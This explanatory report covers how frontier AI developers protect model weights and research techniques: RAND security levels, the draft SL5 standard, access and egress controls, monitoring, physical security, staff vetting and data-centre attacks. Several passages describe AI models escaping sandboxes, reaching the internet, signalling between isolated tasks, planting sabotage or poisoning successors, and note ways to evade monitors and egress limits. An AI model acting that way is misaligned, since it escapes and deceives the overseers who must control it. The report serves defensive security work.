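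The scores also don't measure whether a company at SL4 would withstand an OC4 attack, because the experts scored attacks on a company at SL1. The claim that the SL4 measures are sufficient rests on further expert judgement, and experts begin to disagree sharply at SL4. Some of that judgement relies on secret evidence that outsiders can't check.

RAND expects its assessments to be more likely to underestimate the threat than overestimate it. Capable attackers probably have methods nobody else knows about, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them cheaply. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would have a much harder task if its own government used its powers against domestic companies.

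The five classes use people and money as a measure of skill, which has become less reliable since 2024 because of AI-assisted attacks like those Anthropic described in September 2026. If the trend continues, an operation with an OC2 budget may do what the experts expected only of OC3. The security levels would still be useful as lists of controls, but a company at SL2 would be safe from fewer attackers than the definition suggests.

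### Why know-how is harder to contain

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, half of them in person. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the researchers combined these answers into five-point scores. They then compared the feasibility and defence scores to find where a draft level was too weak or too strong for its attacker.

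The result has 44 routes in nine categories. Most carry over from the study of weights, but six are new:

- elicitation, or drawing information out of people in conversation
- risks from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets

Five of the six involve people and what they say, know or display. They would be of little direct use for stealing weights, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or photograph it from a screen. But many valuable techniques fit on a page. A page of text is about three kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model is more than 300 million times larger. If a limit on outgoing data made stealing that model take a century, the page could still get out in about ten seconds.

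A technique's value also has little to do with its size. According to the Brass-Gershovich study, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The largest technical projects, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal but aren't necessarily the most important. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from how a product behaves, without stealing anything.

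Experts judged that every class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) upwards, could feasibly attack through exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deception of staff and compromised software suppliers. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so ordinary security done well would remove much of the risk to this kind of asset before anyone considered state attackers.

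A stolen technique is less immediately useful than stolen model weights, which are ready to run, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a thief with those resources can use the technique in successive generations of models. A developer might therefore reasonably choose different security levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. It can't neglect the weights entirely, though, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

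The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five classes of attacker and build on the measures for protecting weights. Their central idea is compartmentalisation, dividing sensitive work so that few people or systems hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing research only with teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on protected insights takes place at approved sites. The listed measures include living quarters on site.

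AI research is poorly suited to such divisions because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. AI tools can also undermine these divisions. For example, an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show one team's secrets to someone on another team.

The workshop participants agreed that compartmentalisation was necessary. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical measures essential too, but some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were needed or worth the money. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights. But she warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much.

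### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The group started in March 2025 to work out how a developer could reach the level that RAND had called impossible. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures among the planned outputs.

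The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) drew on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement.

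The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay keeps the original controls, fills in blanks the catalogue leaves to each organisation, and adds guidance, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay focuses this control on operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. When an operation involves weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearances.

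Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary at RAND's OC5 level, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Their standard protects more than RAND did in 2024. It covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality, and it includes the research, inputs and outputs that could help a rival copy or sabotage the models.

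This much protection might be justified in the draft's primary use case, a company close to fully automating AI research, with models that could design their successors. Such a company would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less business by isolating them. Rival states would have strong reasons to steal the models or sabotage the work. Thiergart argued that sabotage would remain a danger even if China caught up with US developers, because a delay of weeks at that stage might be impossible to recover from. That claim depends on how quickly automated research would accelerate, which she acknowledged nobody knows.

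In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as an insider threat. Many of the defences against states would also hinder such a model, but the standard's first version contains none designed specifically for it. Thiergart doubts that any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely and sees containment as a way to gain time to find better solutions.

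The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is asking them to start now on the parts that take years, not to operate at that level yet. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model before ordering a secure building would be too late. The first version therefore covers only the slow parts: a network cut off from the outside world, buildings based on US rules for intelligence facilities, chips with stronger built-in protection, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers.

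Several of these requirements may be unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can keep out a state's agents or whether governments would have to take part. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who aren't US citizens. No one yet has a reliable way to detect hostile content that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data, so the draft requires companies to isolate and screen outside data and to fund research into better methods.

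A preview copy of the SL5 Task Force's website (2026) still lists the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as version 0.1, last updated on June 4, 2026. The updated text (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 controls in ten families. A company that implemented all 43 would not reach SL5, because the standard leaves most of the controls already found in other high-security rules to later versions.

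## How do logical controls stop models from being copied or altered?

Many of the requirements in the SL5 draft and many of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 are logical controls. A dishonest employee and an outsider with a stolen password face mostly the same controls in the same order, although the employee starts out already past some of the early ones.

### Proving who is asking

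Under zero trust, every request needs proof of identity. Employees can prove theirs strongly with a password and a small hardware key that works only on the company's real login page. An attacker who captures the password through a fake page still can't log in without the key. Attackers can still steal the digital pass that a browser keeps after login, so companies make these passes expire quickly and tie each one to a single device.

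Most requests inside a data centre come from programs. For example, a training job requests data from a storage service, which has to determine whether to grant the request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a new rule that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Companies commonly do this by giving each service a secret key and a certificate, and requiring both services to prove that they hold their keys before they exchange data.

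Agents also need their own identities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 working on model training, security and safeguards inside the company, sometimes with no human operator. If such an agent uses an engineer's account, the log records its actions under the engineer's name, and investigators can't tell whether the engineer or the agent copied a file.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to the chips that run the most sensitive models. Each chip gets an identity key at the factory, and chips authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the computers that house them.

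### Less access, for less time

Verifying identity doesn't stop a legitimate employee from copying or altering a model. The next control, least privilege, gives each account only the permissions its work requires, and companies can also limit how long the account has them. An engineer who needs temporary access requests it, gives a reason and loses it when the task ends.

If an engineer needs the weights for two hours a week, standing access leaves the weights exposed through that account for all 168 hours, while temporary access exposes them for about 1% of that time. An intruder who hijacks the account at a random moment usually won't be able to reach the weights. But a patient intruder can wait for the next session or submit a request in the engineer's name, so someone else still has to check requests.

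In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences and began a company-wide effort to harden them. This reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. OpenAI also cut standing privileges. Neither company said how many such accounts remain, so outsiders can't compare the numbers with RAND's SL3 benchmark, which allows 20 people to make copies of the weights.

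### A second person

The simplest check on a request to copy weights is another person's approval. If, hypothetically, each of the 20 people in RAND's benchmark had an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker or having a hijacked account, the chance that the attacker controlled at least one of them would be about 18%. One is enough if any of them can copy the weights alone. If every copy requires two people, the attacker needs at least two, and the chance of that is about 1.7%.

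That figure assumes two dishonest employees can choose each other. If the system picks the second approver at random, the first employee will usually be paired with an honest colleague, who may report the request. NIST's guidance on this control similarly suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

How the two-person rule is enforced also matters. In an approval workflow, software holds the file until a second person approves its release, so an intruder who takes over that software can bypass the approval. Thiergart and colleagues also allow split knowledge, a cryptographic method in which each person holds part of a secret and neither part works alone, so an intruder has to get both. Neither method helps much if the second approver agrees to every request without reading it.

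Two-person approval slows urgent action, and NIST warns organisations to consider this where safety depends on an immediate response. It makes sense to require two people to copy a model but only one to stop it.

### Using the weights without holding them

Most researchers need to use a model but don't need its files, so they can work through a narrow interface. The researcher sends a prompt or an instruction to a service, which reads the weights and returns only the result. The researcher's account has no permission to read the files, so an intruder who hijacks it gains access to the interface but not to the weights.

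Some researchers need closer access to a model, either to inspect its internal activity and study how it computes its answers, or to change its weights through further training. The SL5 draft places these operations inside a weight enclave, a small isolated part of a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside world. The larger network can link offices and data centres, but each enclave must fit inside a single building.

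Code can run inside an enclave only after someone has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it, and the chips check the signature before running it. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding, in which a programmer types a command and sees the result at once, so a researcher has to write an experiment elsewhere, submit it and wait. The draft allows quicker work outside the enclaves. For example, a model in an enclave can design an experiment whose code then runs on a confined machine in the larger network, where it can't reach the weights.

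Signed code can still leak weights if an attacker combines approved operations in an unexpected way. Suppose one approved operation reports the average of any block of weights. An attacker could apply it to blocks containing a single weight and repeat this until they had extracted the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, or that developers could merge several steps into one program and verify that it leaks nothing. They list as an open question whether these defences are feasible for everyday work such as training.

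### Encryption and its keys

Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless without its key. In a common arrangement, each checkpoint has its own key, and a master key encrypts those keys. The master key stays inside a dedicated hardware device, so an intruder who copies the entire storage system still can't decrypt the checkpoints. When a training job needs a checkpoint, it proves its identity to the device, which decrypts that checkpoint's key and logs the request.

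Instead of stealing a key, a thief may try to get the device to unlock it. Encryption won't stop a thief who has hijacked an account with permission to make that request, so the list of accounts that can use each key needs as much care as the list of accounts that can read the files. A company also has to decide whether to keep spare copies of its keys. Spare copies give a thief another target, but without them a hardware fault could destroy a model.

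For links between buildings, the SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product leaves the other's encryption intact. Thiergart and colleagues still don't know whether this would protect a long-distance link against attack by a state. The model also has to be readable while the chips are using it, and confidential computing aims to protect it during that time.

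### Changes that need no exit

The usual defence against sabotage of the weights is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each approved file and sign it. If anyone changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software that loads the model can block it from running.

A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that the file was sound at the time. If an attacker poisons the training data, the finished model will still carry a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all outside data to arrive in a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen it there, and people review what the tools flag, or at least a sample of it. The company records which version of the screening tool checked each item, so it can scan older data again when the tools improve.

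The saboteur might also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether a model could plant hidden flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by the model to be very low but not negligible, and said it couldn't definitively rule out deliberate tampering with training, despite measures against most forms of it. The company has since described one such measure, an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

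### Blocking the way out

A thief who has reached readable weights still has to get them out of the system. Egress controls limit what data may leave, where it may go and how fast. A basic egress control is a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of the effort it began in April.

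Each exception on the list is a possible route out. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July got online through an internal service for fetching software packages. The rules also have to be in force. In July, Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and it found that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to verify the settings before every test. By default, they may allow outside connections only to the model's own interface, and they should keep the passwords for it outside the test environment.

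OpenAI went further and took the training of its frontier models off the internet. In October, it described the work as "building an offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, presents this isolation as part of a wider defence that also includes alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

According to 日本時事新聞, the isolation has three layers:

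- a sandbox, which restricts the files, tools and permissions available to the model
- a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the job from the real one underneath
- a boundary around the whole computing cluster that cuts it off from the internet

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the design aims to ensure that breaking into one job or supporting service does not, by itself, open a path to the internet or other internal networks. In tests, OpenAI's strongest models attacked these boundaries and found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

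The isolation applies only to research. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use a new model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk and then relies more on the model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring. Offline training also does little to stop an employee who already has permission to copy the weights.

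### How fast could a model leave?

A system that serves a model to customers has to send out answers, so its outbound traffic can't be blocked entirely. Limiting the rate of that traffic can still make stealing the weights impractical, because they are much larger than any single answer.

A thief could copy an uncompressed 2-terabyte model (2 × 10¹² bytes) over a 10 Gbit/s link, which carries 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes a second, in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the server normally produces 10,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, a device on its connection could limit outgoing traffic to that rate, 40,000 bytes a second. Copying the model would then take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 579 days.

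But a large service has many servers, and an intruder who controls 1,000 of them can send out a different thousandth of the model from each.

| Route out | Speed | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted 10 Gbit/s link | 1.25 gigabytes a second | About 27 minutes |
| One server limited to its normal output | 40 kilobytes a second | About 579 days |
| 1,000 such servers in parallel | 40 megabytes a second | About 14 hours |
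| 1,000 such servers, with 1% of the output carrying stolen data | 400 kilobytes a second | About 58 days |

Each server in the third row stays within its limit, but the model is still stolen within a day. Together, the 1,000 servers send out about 3.5 terabytes a day, more than the entire model. As a service grows, its legitimate traffic grows too, while the model stays the same size. Limits must therefore apply to the whole fleet as well as to each server.

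A total output limit low enough to make theft slow may be too low for the business. For the theft to take at least a year, the whole fleet could send only about 63 kilobytes a second, less than two servers normally send. A developer with a large public service can't stay under that limit, so it needs other ways to keep stolen data out of its traffic. If monitoring could hold stolen data to 1% of traffic, as in the last row, the developer would have weeks to notice the theft.

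The thief can also shrink the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which lowers its quality somewhat but cuts all the times in the table to a quarter.

The SL5 draft sets the limit on outbound data at the enclave's boundary, so adding servers inside doesn't raise it. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls the software can't switch it off. But if several enclaves hold the same model, their limits add up. If leaking the model from one enclave would take ten years, an attacker who controlled five could take a different fifth from each and finish in two.

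### The dispute over limits

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about whether limits like these would be effective and whether anyone could work under them. The arithmetic partly supports those who thought they would be ineffective, because a limit on each server fails against an attacker who controls the fleet. Thiergart and colleagues reply that a physical limit on the weight enclave keeps working when everything else has failed. It slows any large transfer, including one that nobody notices, whereas monitoring must detect a theft to stop it.

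The limits are less disruptive when less data has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues recommend moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave and sending out only summaries or the final answer. If a model writes nine tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, keeping the reasoning inside would cut the outgoing data by 90%. The limit could then be lowered by the same proportion, and the 14-hour theft in the table would take nearly six days.

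They acknowledge that their approach assumes a model much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. That assumption is reasonable for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case the draft is written for, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The experts may disagree partly because they are picturing different kinds of company.

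The opponents' strongest example is training spread over several sites. Enclaves may not connect directly, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Three US laboratories that trained a model together by exchanging weights would have had to send those weights by courier. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could swap training updates on drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They also haven't settled how low the limits should be.

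### Noticing a theft and stopping it

Logs record who opened what, and anomaly detection searches them for unusual behaviour, such as an account that normally reads a few gigabytes suddenly reading two terabytes. An intruder will try to delete the evidence, so companies send copies of the logs to a system that the intruder's account can't change. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring of individual machines so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

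Agents produce far more activity than people can read. If they take 10 million actions a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff receive 100 false alarms daily. OpenAI therefore monitors in stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

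A half-hour response is too slow if nothing blocks the transfer, because the whole model in the example could be copied out in 27 minutes. Automatic responses are faster. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version covers higher-risk training, where Anthropic had to avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

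OpenAI's *Control Room* described in November a central system that the company built to stop jobs quickly. It covers every research job that runs a model, and it stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI is working to remove the delay, which arises because that software briefly stores earlier permissions. Researchers don't have to build an off switch into their own programs.

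At 10 Gbit/s, about 44 gigabytes could leave in 35 seconds, roughly 2% of the example model. That is too little to be much use as a copy of the weights, but enough for millions of pages of documents. Deciding to stop can take far longer than stopping. 日本時事新聞 reported that when a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In that time, an open 10 Gbit/s link could send the example model more than five times.

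If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again. An attacker therefore can't free a model by disabling the system, but could halt research. Control Room works by refusing requests for model output, so it can't stop a thief who copies a checkpoint straight from storage. Stopping that depends on the controls on accounts, keys and outgoing traffic.

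## What must physical security add?

Accounts, keys and limits on outgoing data all depend on physical machines, and someone who can touch those machines may be able to bypass these controls. A device that limits outgoing data sits between two cables, and an intruder who joins the cables directly removes the limit. Most servers also have a maintenance port through which staff can restart the machine or replace its software. An intruder who plugs into that port may bypass the login page, the permissions and the logs.

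A thief in the room doesn't need the network either, because a 2-terabyte model fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone. At 2 gigabytes a second, which is fast for such a drive, copying the model takes about 17 minutes. Encryption protects stored checkpoints, but not weights that a chip is using. The intruder might instead plant a device, such as a tap on a cable or a small radio transmitter.

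### From a locked cage to a sealed room

An ordinary commercial data centre already keeps most strangers out. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists badges, fingerprint or similar checks, guards and cameras. It adds a second proof of identity at the doors to critical areas, since a thief can clone a badge. The site keeps its footage and entry logs for 90 days, and it tracks and destroys old hardware so that nobody can recover weights from a discarded drive. Several customers often share one hall, and each keeps its servers in a locked cage.

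These measures work less well against a patient attacker or someone with a badge. RAND models a standard state operation as lasting a year. If a visitor plants a device in January and staff find it in June, the footage of the visit will be gone.

RAND's higher levels call for checkpoints, device bans and armed guards, and the draft SL5 standard adds rules for how to construct the building. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected models and secrets, and Black Zones, which have no network path to those models and secrets. Both can be in the same building. A research office in San Francisco that connects to the protected network must also be a Red Zone, so the rules apply well outside the data centre. Anthropic had already promised to sweep its offices for hidden devices, as NBC Miami reported in 2025.

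Red Zones borrow requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for closely held classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, even where pipes and air ducts pass through. Windows are allowed only if a safety code requires them, and they must not open, let radio signals through or allow anyone to see in. Soundproofing protects techniques that a researcher can explain in a sentence, but not model weights, which can't practically be conveyed by speech. A company therefore has to decide what it is guarding against before it can choose which parts of the directive to apply.

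In the original US system, a government official certifies each room. Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, so the person who approves the room works for the company that paid for it.

### One repair visit

Suppose a chip fails in a rack that runs a protected model, and the manufacturer sends a technician to replace it. Most of the rules for this visit come from the SL5 draft, and the rest come from RAND's levels or common practice at secure sites.

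The developer checks the technician's background in advance and adds their name to a list that a guard consults at the fence. The fence and the controlled areas behind it give staff several chances to notice an intruder before they reach the Red Zone. Inside the building, the technician leaves their phone, laptop and watch in a locker. Thiergart and colleagues ban all wireless devices from Red Zones, and a phone is also a camera, a microphone and a storage device.

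People enter the Red Zone through a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors. The inner door stays shut until the outer one has closed and the person inside has proved their identity in more than one way, so a borrowed badge is much less useful than at an ordinary door. Sensors check that nobody else has followed them in.

Only custodians, who hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearances, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including employees one clearance lower, must have a custodian beside them throughout, and the site logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so one custodian can't take the technician in alone.

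At the rack, the custodians match the new part's serial number to the delivery record and watch the repair. The old part stays behind to be destroyed. Guards search the technician and the tool bag at the exit, which also has a vestibule. A search can find a hidden drive but not a device that the technician left in the rack, so the site still needs regular sweeps. The custodians also have to understand the work well enough to tell a diagnostic cable from a tap, or they could watch sabotage without recognizing it.

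This takes a lot of trusted people's time. If a site has 100,000 chips and 5% need a repair each year, technicians make about 14 repairs a day. If two custodians spend two hours on each, that takes about 55 hours a day, or seven full shifts. The company could save time by repairing machines in batches. If it appoints more custodians instead, it adds to the small group of people who could do the most damage.

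### Signals, cables and alarms

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio and electrical signals that vary with the data it processes, and someone with a receiver nearby may be able to reconstruct some of that data. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such leaks and the defences against them. In a Red Zone, radio shielding surrounds the room, and dedicated equipment smooths the power supply to stop anyone learning anything from the current the machines draw.

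Racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must cut signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting out at most one ten-billionth of their power. A second reason for shielding the racks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. They cite no case of this.

An attacker seems unlikely to steal a whole model through emissions. Even at one kilobyte a second, a generous assumption, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 63 years. But a typical 32-byte encryption key would leak in about a thirtieth of a second. Emissions shielding is therefore worth paying for mainly because it protects keys and other short secrets.

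Cables need protection wherever traffic from a weight enclave leaves the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened conduit and tamper alarms even when the traffic is encrypted, so that if the encryption equipment has a flaw, an attacker still has to reach the cable. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but not along the full length of a line across a continent.

The alarm rules were written for rooms that hold documents. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock the material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if it is left out. A server that runs all night can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems the better fit. Someone copying readable weights at 2 gigabytes a second would have 600 gigabytes, or 30%, of the example model after 5 minutes and 90% after 15. A saboteur could succeed within either limit, because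 a few minutes with an axe can stop a machine for weeks.

### What can an employer find out?

Escorts and alarms are of little use if the custodian of the weights works for the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights, with more extensive checks at higher levels.

| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
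| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their referees; notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on protected systems; restrictions after leaving |

The form copies the one used for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files for applicants' names or ask a foreign security service about their relatives. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors and forbids them to discriminate by national origin. A company with offices in several countries must follow different rules in each.

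Employers also can't foresee what will happen to people after hiring them. An honest engineer may run into debt, or a foreign government may threaten the engineer's parents. Under the draft, the checks recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest, so if a state recruits a custodian between checks, the next one would be more than six months away, on average. Continuous monitoring is meant to cover the gap. NIST's guidance notes that some insider crimes follow visible conflicts or resentment at work, which personnel records may show, but it warns that using those records raises privacy concerns. The records might also miss a disciplined agent who shows no conflict or resentment.

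Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible in the private sector. They rely partly on the two-person rule to make up for the scheme's weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic considered a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, according to its *Previous goals*. The trial was one of several candidate projects, and in April the company chose two others, an isolated research environment and a way to verify which weights had produced an output.

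### Other people's hands on the hardware

A supplier, courier or subcontractor can tamper with a server before it reaches the developer. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to inspect hardware for counterfeits and tampering, use several suppliers where they can, and use contracts to hold their suppliers' suppliers to the same security rules. But few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so developers can't always find a second supplier.

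The draft calls for companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, including checks such as whether a chip rejects unsigned software. Testing one chip can reveal a fault that every chip shares, but sampling is poor at finding tampering limited to a few chips. If an attacker has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the company would have to test about a quarter of the delivery, and the tests would still have to detect the tampering.

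In a rented data centre, the landlord's staff already have access to the building. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "insiders" can't reasonably include employees and executives of Microsoft, Google or Amazon. If that is right, the standard had to protect against the people who run the buildings. Under the SL5 draft, a landlord's engineers without the top clearance would need an escort to enter a Red Zone in their own data centre. The alternative is hardware that keeps the weights unreadable even to the people who maintain it.

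Tenants in a shared data centre are also exposed to attacks aimed at their neighbours. In October 2026, someone tried to set fire to premises in Vilnius where SpaceX keeps equipment for Starlink, its satellite internet network. Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets SpaceX premises housing Starlink equipment* (2026) reported that the attack took place on the grounds of a commercial data centre. The fire was contained, but any other customer on the site could have lost its servers. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said that SpaceX had received a warning a day or two earlier, and he linked the attempt to what he described as a Russian effort to disrupt Starlink.

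If a site is abroad, the host government's officials may arrive with a warrant, its laws govern what the company may ask job applicants, and its enemies may have drones.

### When the attacker wants the site to stop

In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. AWS described structural damage and loss of power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

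Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling. A customer who uses several zones can survive a failure in one, provided the zones fail independently. Separate power supplies protect against a blown transformer, but a war can hit every zone in the same week. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard redundancy failed when strikes damaged several sites at once.

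The disruption lasted for months:

- Later in March, the Bahrain region suffered another disruption after reports of drone activity, according to Verdict.
- On 30 April, Amazon expected repairs in both countries to take several more months, and it had suspended billing there, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported.
- On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Bahrain was still effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for its return.

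*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. A developer that wants the same protection for a model needs a copy of the weights far away, despite the added risk of theft. Encrypting the copy reduces that risk, but the developer then also needs a key stored outside the original building in case that building is destroyed.

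Fences, vestibules and escorts would not have stopped the drones. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the UAE was considering underground data centres. Private companies can harden a roof, but air defence is a job for governments. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) urges policymakers to consider how to protect the buildings that so many daily services depend on.

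Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine as well as the Gulf. A drone strike on the Russian city of Vladimir hit a data centre belonging to the technology company Yandex. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that it was the third strike on the company's sites. In the United States, the trouble so far has been threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026) in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

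Data centres also fail without an attacker. The number of fires and power failures has doubled since 2024, according to a register cited in DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. The industry has also grown quickly, so the risk to any one building may have risen much less. Spare power, fire barriers and distant backups help with both accidents and sabotage, so they are easier to justify than defences against sabotage alone.

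### Why the work has to start years early

A company can ban phones in a day, but adding a shielded shell to a hall full of running machines is much harder, so Thiergart and colleagues want shielding included in the construction plans as far as possible. Chip security features take even longer because they have to be in the design before it goes to the factory. A customer who asks for them once the chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

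Anthropic now faces these decisions as it builds its own data centres. It had rented its computing power from cloud companies until it began hiring former Google managers to develop its own sites, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme with Fluidstack to build data centres in Texas and New York, the first due to open during 2026. A developer that owns its sites can decide who enters them, but it also has to do the guarding and vetting that it used to leave to the cloud company.

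On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It said both matter more as it builds its own sites and runs more of its work on bare metal (directly on the machines, without a cloud provider's software). The target date is 1 July 2027. If construction has kept to schedule, some of the buildings will have been open for at least six months by then. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of security improvements, so it could meet the goal with some of the physical work unfinished.

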